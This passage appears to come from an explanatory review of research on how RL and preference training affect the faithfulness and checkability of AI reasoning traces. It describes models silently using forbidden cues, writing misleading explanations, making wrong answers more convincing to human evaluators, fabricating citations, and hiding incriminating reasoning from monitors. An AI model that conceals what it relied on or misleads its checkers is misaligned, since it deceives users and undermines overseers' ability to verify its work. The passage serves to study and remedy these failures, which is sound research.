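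To find out what training does with these rewards, take a result from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The best possible model under a reward with a KL penalty gives each text its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β means strong training. Treat each strategy as a single option with its average reward, and set β to 0.2:

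| Strategy | Starting share | Average reward | Share × exp(reward/0.2) | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the sheet and admit it | 30% | 0.45 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Use the sheet silently | 30% | 0.95 | 34.7 | 76% |
| Work honestly | 40% | 0.60 | 8.0 | 18% |

Among responses that used the sheet, the share that admitted it fell from half before training to about 8% after. Accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, so a developer who watched only the accuracy and the reward would think training had gone well.

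With weaker training the shift is smaller. At β = 1, the shares come to about 24%, 39% and 37%. If the model never used the sheet silently before training, the share of silent use would stay at zero, because training only multiplies the starting share.

The calculation simplifies the theory, because the formula really applies to each text separately and so would also favour the honest attempts that happen to come out right. Applied that way, it gives final shares of about 4%, 52% and 44%. Silent use still gains the most, but honest work does much better than in the table. This version assumes that training can make honest work more accurate without limit, while the table assumes that training can't make it more accurate at all. A real model would probably fall somewhere between.

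Removing the penalty for admissions would not solve the problem. Disclosed and hidden use of the sheet would then both earn 0.95, and the final shares would be about 45% for each, with 10% for honest work. The model would have no incentive either to hide or to disclose its use of the sheet, and it would ignore the instruction nine times out of ten.

### What a test adds

Now add a test that catches silent use 80% of the time, at a cost of 1 whenever it does. The average reward for silent use falls to 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15, and the other two rewards stay the same:

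| Strategy | Average reward with the test | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the sheet and admit it | 0.45 | 25% |
| Use the sheet silently | 0.15 | 6% |
| Work honestly | 0.60 | 70% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. About 82% of the responses that use the sheet now mention using it. Accuracy drops to 71%, lower than before training, because the model more often does the work itself and gets it wrong.

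The judge has not become any better at reading. The new reward contains a fact that no response contains, namely what the model does when the sheet is different. Someone has to run the model again to get it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the contrast formally. Ordinary training scores each prompt and response separately, as REWARD(x, y). They propose adding a function of several prompts and responses together:

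φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

For faithfulness, x₁ is the original prompt and x₂ is an altered one. φ is 0 if the trace explains the difference in the model's behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. Two models that write identical text on x₁ can get different scores because they may behave differently on x₂. Ferreira and colleagues similarly gave a reward model the result of a changed prompt, which reduced misleading explanations in two controlled settings.

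The test has to be fairly good, though. Hiding the sheet pays better than admitting it as long as

chance of being caught × cost of being caught < cost of admitting

In the example, 0.8 × 1 is greater than 0.5, so admitting use earns more reward. But if the test is to remove the right solution from the sheet and check whether the answer changes, it can't detect silent use on problems the model can solve unaided. If the model can solve 60% of the problems, the test catches silent use only about 40% of the time. Silent use then earns 0.55, and its final share is about 30%, compared with 18% for admitted use. Putting a wrong solution on the sheet should catch more cases, because a model that copies it would get a problem wrong that it could have solved.

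Training on a badly designed test can fail altogether. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, rewarded a model according to how much its behaviour depended on its reasoning. The reward did not measurably improve faithfulness over a reward for accuracy alone, and the quantity it targeted did not increase either. The paper suggests that disturbing the reasoning mostly disrupts the format. A model can therefore come to rely on having some text in the reasoning slot without relying on what the text says. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between rewards, so one successful run would have been weak evidence that the reward worked.

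Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that reports what it believes and one that reports what its evaluators would judge true can give the same answers throughout training, then differ on questions the evaluators cannot check. This is the equal-text argument applied to behaviour during training instead of text. The theorem rules out certainty, but it does not establish how often such training produces honest agents, and a test of behaviour can still help a lot, as it does in the example.

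### Starting habits and ease of learning

Even if two models earn the same reward, training may be far more likely to produce one than the other. The equal-text argument shows that the reward cannot favor either model, but other factors can make one more likely.

One factor is how the model behaved before this training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models learn a strong habit from human writing during pretraining and tend to use their traces much as people use language. This starting behavior matters because, in the reweighting formula, every final share is proportional to a starting share. A model that starts out mentioning nearly every cue will keep doing so unless the reward substantially favors leaving cues out.

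There is some evidence that the habit survives heavy training. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked monitorability through two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and did not materially decline afterwards. OpenAI describes the trace in this kind of training as a private space where the model can think without being punished, so these runs had no judge marking down the trace, as the invented example does. The result suggests that strong training does not by itself make traces much harder to monitor, but it cannot show what a penalty on the trace would do.

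Whether a model uses its trace also depends on how easy each solution is to learn. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to combine long lists of mathematical operations without writing a trace. One version of the task can be solved by a method that needs no trace, but the models got only a quarter of the answers right with 128 operations because they never fully learned the method. So a model may keep using its trace even when, in principle, it doesn't need to.

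Ease of learning can work for or against faithfulness. A model that uses the sheet silently has to copy the answer and write a derivation that hides the copying, which may be harder than solving the problem. But for the model that thinks the third side is 5 + 12, copying is surely easier than learning Pythagoras' theorem. The outcome depends on the task and the model, so a developer cannot rely on ease of learning to favor faithfulness without testing.

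### When the task forces the work into the trace

A stronger objection to the equal-text argument is that one of the two models cannot exist when a task is too long to do without writing anything down. No model can solve such a task while ignoring its trace.

The reason is the design of the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers in order. Later layers can send their results back to earlier ones only by writing a token that the model then reads as input. A calculation with more sequential steps than the layers can handle must therefore go through the trace. Korbak and colleagues conclude that for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers have to use the trace as working memory.

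He and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it, however much it does in parallel. Then, for every transformer and every way of training it:

accuracy after replacing the trace with text unrelated to its content ≤ ceiling

If a model scores 90% on a task where it could score at most 20% without its reasoning trace, at least 70 percentage points of its accuracy depend on what the trace contains.

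The main test task amounts to following an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. On long enough lists, a model that doesn't write down intermediate results can do no better than guessing, which gives 1.7% accuracy. Small transformers that wrote down the running result were right every time, for lists of up to 128 rotations. Replacing this trace with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Accuracy also fell to chance when the trace was replaced in models trained further with a reward for the final answer alone, so the trace mattered even though the reward didn't depend on its text.

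The theorem applies only when the list is long enough, so real models can do some computation without writing a trace. An eight-layer model trained without a trace got 89% on lists of 64 rotations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this capacity as the longest chain of simple operations a model can carry out between one readable output and the next. For the Gemma 3 family, the paper calculates upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. These are basic operations such as additions and multiplications, so the bounds correspond to far fewer steps of what a person would call reasoning.

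How much a model can work out unseen depends mainly on its design. If L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of the model's internal activity, the bound for a standard transformer grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so doubling the length of the text barely changes it. For a recurrent network, which passes its internal state directly from one token to the next, the corresponding bound is (L + T) log D, which keeps growing as the text gets longer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) expects the bound to grow slowly as standard transformers are scaled up, but says it could be much larger for models that reason in internal states they never turn into words. Its measure deliberately ignores ordinary reinforcement learning, so it limits how much a model can work out unseen but cannot show whether a reward has changed what the model writes.

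A trace can be necessary without being faithful. He and colleagues say that their theorems do not require the trace to be faithful or readable. On two sets of competition maths problems and a broader maths benchmark, replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four openly available models by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the answers depend on the traces. But when the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's traces on one of the competitions, the model got 33% of the problems right, and 38% of the half-traces already stated the answer. Much of what the model takes from its trace at the end may be the answer written there, and its use of that answer is little evidence of how it was reached. Korbak and colleagues add that even on a hard task, a trace might show only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden.

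The largest gap in the necessity argument is that a shortcut can make a hard task easy. A model may need a trace to work out a long chain of rotations, but not to copy the result from the prompt. Similarly, if the answer to a competition problem is on the sheet, the model mostly has to find the right line. In the invented example, making the problems harder would therefore do little to stop silent use of the sheet. It would even increase the incentive to use it, because honest work would succeed less often. The argument applies better to misbehaviour that itself takes long reasoning, such as planning sabotage while avoiding detection. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks are of this kind, but they leave open whether all of them are.

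## Training on human preferences

When a response includes an explanation, a reward model's score can depend on whether the explanation is clear, supports the answer and follows the prompt's instructions. The score is based only on the text, so an accurate explanation and an invented one with the same wording receive the same score. The people whose choices were used to train the reward model usually could not tell the two apart either.

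### How an admission affects the score

Ferreira and colleagues used a reward model to score three responses by Llama-3.3-70B to each of 200 "Math Book" problems: a wrong answer, a right answer that didn't mention the solution sheet, and a right answer that admitted using it. The penalty for admissions described in the previous section appeared only when the prompt banned using the solutions. Without the ban, right answers scored highly with or without an admission, so this reward model penalises breaking an instruction, not admissions in general.

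### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

Ferreira and colleagues then tested what happens when such scores guide a model. They used 3,000 Math Book problems for training and 254 for testing. In a second task, BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. For example, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "his" or "her" service. The prompt tells the model not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs.

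Each task has a forbidden cue that the experimenters can remove. In Math Book they swap out the relevant solution, as in the triangle example, and in BiasQA they replace the profession with a neutral word such as "person". The reliance gap is the resulting drop in correct answers on Math Book, or in stereotyped answers on BiasQA.

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, guided by a Skywork reward model with either 8 or 27 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B judged whether each response acknowledged the cue. It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 95 of 100 Math Book responses but on only 79 of 100 BiasQA responses, where it tended to find acknowledgements that weren't there. The BiasQA acknowledgement rates are therefore probably too high.

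### Picking the best of sixteen responses

Best-of-N selection shows what a reward model favours before any training takes place. These are the results with the larger reward model:

| | Single response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: right answers, solution present | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: right answers, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: acknowledges the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
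| BiasQA: stereotyped answers, profession present | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: acknowledges the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Most of the accuracy gain on Math Book seems to come from the reward model's ability to pick out right answers, since accuracy rose by 18 points when the solution was available to copy and by 22 points when it was not. The reliance gap shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, though it had little room to grow because accuracy with the solution had reached 93.6%. Ferreira and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the reward model promotes deceptive explanations, because accuracy rose while acknowledgement fell, but the fall amounts to about three responses out of 254.

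The BiasQA result is much better evidence. Selection hardly changed the share of stereotyped answers when the profession was removed, but raised it by almost 16 points when the profession was present. The reliance gap grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, while acknowledgement rose by only 7 points. The selected responses included more acknowledgements than before, but also more stereotyped answers without one.

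The researchers also judged explanations individually, counting one as unfaithful if the answer was right (or stereotyped), the response did not acknowledge the cue, and the answer to the altered prompt was no longer right (or stereotyped). This count rose steadily as N increased. However, they compared the best of N responses to the original prompt with a randomly chosen response to the altered one. Because selection improved only the responses to the original prompt, the count would have risen even if the cue had no effect on the model's answers.

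### Training on preference pairs

In direct preference optimisation, the chosen response c was the highest-scoring of ten and the rejected response r the lowest-scoring. Training minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(c)/π_ref(c)) − log(π(r)/π_ref(r)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the reference model. A smaller β lets the model drift further from the reference. The formula treats the trace and the answer as one text, so a misleading trace can become more probable just because it came with a correct answer.

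The results below are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token:

| Reward model used in training | Math Book accuracy, with / without solution | Acknowledges solution | BiasQA stereotype rate, with / without profession | Acknowledges stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.8% / 56.7% | 1.6% | 60.3% / 55.6% | 26.3% |
| Skywork 8B | 78.2% / 55.4% | 4.2% | 63.4% / 55.4% | 15.1% |
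| Skywork 27B | 81.6% / 57.7% | 4.3% | 65.9% / 48.4% | 25.8% |

Training increased reliance on the cue in every row. In Math Book, accuracy without the solution barely changed, unlike with best-of-16, so nearly all of the improvement depended on having the solution. The reliance gap grew from 18 points to 23 and 24. The researchers also took the majority answer from 16 sampled responses per question. Across both tasks, both reward models and both decoding methods, the gap grew in seven of eight comparisons, while the corresponding difference in acknowledgement grew by less or fell.

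This does not mean that training taught the model to stop acknowledging the cues it used. In Math Book, acknowledgement of using the solution rose slightly after training. In BiasQA, acknowledgement fell sharply with the smaller reward model, but it also fell from 14.3% to 3.9% on prompts with the profession removed, which had no cue to acknowledge. Some of the fall may therefore come from the judge finding fewer false acknowledgements.

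One likely reason is that the original model admitted using the solution only 2.7% of the time, so ten sampled responses would include an admission for about one prompt in four. Correctness also affected the score more than admissions did, so most pairs probably taught the model to get the right answer, and copying is one way to do that. If training rewards correct answers, a model that already copies silently will do so more often.

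The result was clearer for the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Preference optimisation made it rely far more on a forbidden source, but it acknowledged this only slightly more often at best. After training with the 27B reward model, its Math Book reliance gap rose from 7.9 points to 26.2, while the difference in acknowledgement fell from 2.8 points to 0.5. With the 8B reward model, the reliance gap rose to 24.4 points and the difference in acknowledgement rose slightly to 3.3.

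### Giving the reward model the result of a test

The remedy that Ferreira and colleagues propose leaves the reward model as it is and changes what it reads:

1. Sample a response to the original prompt.
2. Remove the cue and sample a response to the altered prompt.
3. Compare the two answers.
4. If the comparison suggests that the model relied on the cue, add a sentence to the end of the first response admitting this.
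5. Have the reward model score the response with the added sentence.

In Math Book, the sentence says that the response used the solutions, so the reward model can penalise a violation that was hidden in the original response.

They tried two rules for step 4. The any-change rule adds the sentence whenever the two answers differ. The cued-change rule adds it only if the original answer is right (or stereotyped) and the other is not. The table compares them with the ordinary reward model, using the 27B version throughout and greedy decoding for the trained models:

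| | Ordinary | Any-change | Cued-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, Math Book: right answers | 93.6% | 92.3% | 87.5% |
| Best of 16, BiasQA: stereotyped answers | 72.4% | 65.7% | 57.5% |
| After training, Math Book: unfaithful explanations | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| After training, BiasQA: unfaithful explanations | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

For best-of-16, a perfect remedy would lower the first two rows to the rates without the cue, 78.6% and 51.5%. The cued-change rule achieved 41% of that reduction in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA, while the any-change rule achieved 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response had very little effect, so the improvement came from the test result, not the wording.

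After training, the remedy produced fewer unfaithful explanations than the ordinary reward model in 14 of 16 comparisons. It undid the damage from preference training but did not fix the original model's unfaithfulness, which was already 24.8% in Math Book and 13.7% in BiasQA. In Math Book, the cued-change rule reduced the reliance gap from 23.9 points to 18.6, almost exactly its level before preference training.

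It also did little to make the Math Book responses more candid. With best-of-16, 1.8% acknowledged the solution under the cued-change rule, against 1.7% with the ordinary reward model. This is expected, because the added sentence goes on responses whether or not they had already admitted using the solution. The remedy penalises using the cue even when the model discloses it, so neither hiding nor admitting that use now brings an advantage.

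The test is noisy. If a model can solve a problem unaided half the time, an honest right answer has a 50% chance of being paired with a wrong answer to the altered prompt and getting a false confession. The original model's results show this kind of variation. At least 24.8% of its Math Book answers went from right to wrong when the solution was removed, yet accuracy fell by only 18.1 points. At least 6.7% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, and removing the solution is unlikely to have caused those improvements. Comparing several responses to each prompt would reduce the noise but take more compute.

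The remedy requires the developer to know in advance which cue to worry about, remove it without changing anything else that matters, and run the model again on the altered prompt. The cued-change rule also requires knowing which answer the cue favours. Finally, the reward model has to penalise the added sentence, which it probably wouldn't do if the prompt didn't forbid using the cue.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, using one language model to look for protected information in a prompt and another to rewrite the prompt without it. They did test the Math Book models on 300 multiple-choice questions about software. The cued-change rule reduced the reliance gap in three of four comparisons and the any-change rule in two, while acknowledgement was about the same. This is weak evidence that the benefit carries over to a new subject.

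### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how preference-style training affects human readers. They compared models on two tasks before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with a reward that stands in for human judgement.

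In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one reward model on people's verdicts on such arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. In the programming task, a different 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. They chose this rule because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly run a few simple tests.

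They then hired 35 people to evaluate the reading answers and 10 students to evaluate the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators were not told which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
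|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely increased. The last column gives the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct) on problems the models got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

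The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as a quotation full of statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program from before training passed 58.3%, but its code was clear enough for evaluators to find the error.

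This experiment measures how convincing wrong answers are, not how faithful the reasoning is. Nobody altered the prompts to find out why the model chose an answer, and in the reading task the model answered before it gave its argument. These measurements would not detect a model that sincerely argued for a wrong answer, or one that gave a false account of how it found a right one.

It does add evidence from real readers, which Ferreira and colleagues lack. For those readers, training made plausibility a worse guide to correctness. The programming result also shows that rewarding code for passing quick checks can make it less readable, even though readable code would have helped the people checking it.

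### A dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model had access to the passage. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it had no good way to check whether the argument was correct. The model in training received only part of the passage, because the code cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. GPT-4o judged that more than 86% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

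The critics first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward model, in which reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. They also found that the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

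When the critics kept the new model and prompts but again withheld most of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from providing the full passage. Either the newer model or the new prompts stopped the original decline, but the critics did not test which.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they intended the reward models to be flawed, because real judges also work with limited information. This is a fair defence of the reward model, since people often rate answers about documents they haven't read, but a weaker one of shortening the passage for the model being trained. That model often could not have found the right answer, so arguing better was about the only way to improve its score.

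The reading result is best treated as an extreme case, in which the model can't work out the answer and the judge can't check it. It is poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming experiment had a similar but milder problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short. Chandna and colleagues ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that the trained models' arguments were any less misleading to readers. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly this experiment demonstrates it.

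Wen and colleagues had also run a comparison that supports the critics' general point. When they rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem came from what the original reward failed to check, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Newer evidence on unchecked claims

Later studies have found other misleading features in the responses of models trained on approval, though they examined responses in general and not the causes of answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) also became more frequent on a benchmark called Marketplace. All four can make an answer more satisfying to someone who doesn't check it.

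Citations make a good test of this idea because a fake reference looks like a real one until someone looks it up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to 12 open-weight models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% in those with further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the pretrained-only ones.

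Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A judge who counted citations without checking them would therefore have rewarded the further-trained models, which also invented more citations.

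This does not show that such judges caused the fabrication. Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and the models may simply have learned to supply citations when asked. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it did not. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a reward model that grades each step of the reasoning may still fail to capture which steps the answer causally depends on.

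### When preferences can reward disclosure

Preference optimisation does not require judges to favour a neat explanation over an honest one. Admissions did not lower the Math Book scores once the researchers removed the ban. Judges could even prefer responses that reveal an outside source or admit to a guess, and training on their choices would then make such statements more common.

The statements might not be true, though. If judges give extra credit for "I used the sheet", a model that solved the triangle problem itself could add this sentence to get the credit. Judges who value disclosure but can't verify it may end up with a model that routinely says it used the sheet, whether or not it did. An auditor would find those statements almost as useless as no disclosure at all.

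The counterfactual test offers a way to check. Ferreira and colleagues used it to penalise reliance on the cue, but judges could instead compare its result with what the response claims:

| | Response admits using the sheet | Response does not mention the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on the sheet | Accurate | Hidden use |
| Answer does not depend on the sheet | False confession | Accurate |

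Rewarding only the accurate cells would favour honesty without discouraging use of the sheet. If the prompt bans the sheet, a developer would want honest work without it to score highest, admitted use to score lower and hidden use to score lowest. The scores in the earlier invented example followed this order once it included a test.

Preference optimisation can use a ranking by faithfulness, since it works with any pairs of better and worse responses. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) samples several traces for each prompt, scores them with a faithfulness metric, and uses the highest-scoring trace as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. The metric takes a lot of compute, so the paper builds the pairs before training starts. Human approval doesn't affect the ranking, so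 a clumsy trace can rank above a polished one if it scores higher on the metric.

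## Training for reasoning that a weaker model can check

Preference training goes wrong when a wrong answer with a convincing argument scores as well as a right one. One remedy is to also train the judge on arguments written to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2024 with the prover-verifier game, in which a strong model writes solutions and a much weaker model judges them. The game is meant to make solutions easier to check, not more faithful to the strong model's actual reasoning. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to check work they could not have produced.

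### Training for the right answer alone

The researchers first trained a model without a judge. The model, from the GPT-4 family, had been lightly fine-tuned on maths text that included human-written derivations, and they rewarded it for correct final answers to grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

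Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

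### The helpful prover, the sneaky prover and the verifier

In the game, a verifier reads a problem and one solution, and estimates whether the answer is correct. One large model writes the solutions, playing one of two roles depending on its prompt. As the helpful prover, it tries to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts. As the sneaky prover, it is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and tries to get the wrong solution accepted.

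Write h(x) for the helpful solution to problem x, s(x) for the sneaky one, and v for the verifier's score between 0 and 1. As before, correct(x, z) is 1 if solution z reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The verifier's reward is:

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), correct(x, s(x)))]

E stands for the average over problems, and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the verifier's score matches the truth. The provers' combined reward is:

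R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − correct(x, s(x)))]

The second input to r is 1 when the solution fits the prover's role, meaning it is correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one. Any solution that fits the role must get a higher reward than any that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, the reward must increase with the verifier's score.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that these rewards lead to completeness and soundness, the two conditions for checkability. They assume that the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers then choose their best replies. A verifier that incurs no penalty must score the sneaky prover's solution at 0. Since the sneaky prover picks the wrong solution that scores highest, every other wrong solution must score 0 too, which is soundness. The helpful prover gets the highest reward by being right, and a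 verifier that incurs no penalty scores its right solutions at 1, which is completeness.

The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real models are more limited, and nothing guarantees that training them will reach this equilibrium.

### A round of training

The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems from ChatGPT to a grade-school maths dataset and gave half of the problems to each player, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same one. They then repeated these steps:

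1. Start from the original verifier and train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Start from the original prover and train it by reinforcement learning against this verifier, assigning the helpful or sneaky role at random.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the pool for the next verifier.

Only the pool of solutions carries over between rounds. A trick that worked in round 1 becomes a training example in round 2, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one.

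The reward that worked best in practice differs a little from the theory. Let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the average score of the model's other attempts at that problem in the same role:

| | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, V′ above 0 | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong answer, V′ above 0 | −V′ | V′ |
| V′ of 0 or below | −1 | −1 |

The last row breaks the rule that a solution that fits its role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, since a correct but unconvincing helpful solution also gets −1. The researchers tried a reward that followed the rule, and training went worse. They suspect the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier recognise which role had written a solution without learning to find errors. With the reward in the table, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the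 first round, but hardly better than chance in the last.

### Accuracy and human judges

The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training separate attackers with three different rewards. A verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three from the second round on, for as long as the attacks ran. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute needed several more rounds to do the same.

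When the verifier was much smaller than the prover, with a ten-thousandth of its budget, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that different training settings might have fixed either problem.

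The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible to them as the starting model's, and it solved considerably more problems. But it achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for right answers alone, a shortfall called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

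The size of the legibility tax depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues say they could have stopped the answer-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. A comparison at equal legibility would probably show a tax of less than 20 points.

The evidence from human judges is also uneven. The main study had 75 contractors and about 16,000 judgements, but it did not include the sneaky prover's solutions. Its wrong solutions were mistakes by models meant to give correct solutions. The finding that contractors judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds comes from an earlier pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have got tired or learned as they went. The paper calls the pilot potentially flawed.

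If the decline is real, it supports using a small model as a stand-in for people, since the errors that were hard for the verifier to catch were also hard for them. But it would also mean that people became easier to deceive. Unlike the verifier, the contractors weren't trained on each round's deceptive solutions. So there is decent evidence that the game makes honest work easier for people to check, but none that it protects them from a dishonest prover, and for that they would want the trained verifier's help.

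### Why training needs a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game without roles, rewarding the prover based only on the verifier's score. This is essentially how developers train against a reward model. The prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, and the researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Adding these errors to the verifier's training data usually delayed this collapse, and some verifiers eventually got through a full round without one. But contractors became no better at judging the solutions, according to the same flawed pilot.

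The original game differs because the helpful prover gets no reward for a convincing wrong solution, while the sneaky prover is trained to produce them. If a verifier favours a confident tone, the sneaky prover will write wrong solutions in that tone, and the next verifier will learn to discount it. The helpful prover then needs something that wrong solutions can't easily imitate, such as a calculation with every step written out. The helpful prover's solutions became well structured even though the reward had no term for layout or detail.

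Plausibility depends on a text and its readers, but checkability also requires that no wrong solution could have passed, including solutions the model never wrote. A judge's approval therefore can't establish checkability until someone has tried hard to get that judge to approve a wrong solution.

OpenAI gives two sneaky solutions to the same problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly makes Shawna 9, then claims that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it writes that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. All of the round 3 arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error. GPT-4's ratings of short passages suggest a similar trend across the sneaky solutions. The worst passage in each stayed about as bad, but the rest became more sound.

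In this game, correct(x, z) checks only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through a broken derivation therefore counts as correct, and the verifier learns to accept it. Such solutions are probably rare on easy problems. In synthetic grade-school problems, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found invalid traces behind 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations, but behind 31.6% on problems with 23. A verifier trained on answer labels for problems like the 23-operation ones would learn to accept many bad arguments.

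### Weaker checkers since 2024

The 2024 experiment used one dataset of short, standardised problems with known answers. Later research has looked at how well weaker models can check stronger ones on harder material, mostly without training either model for the task.

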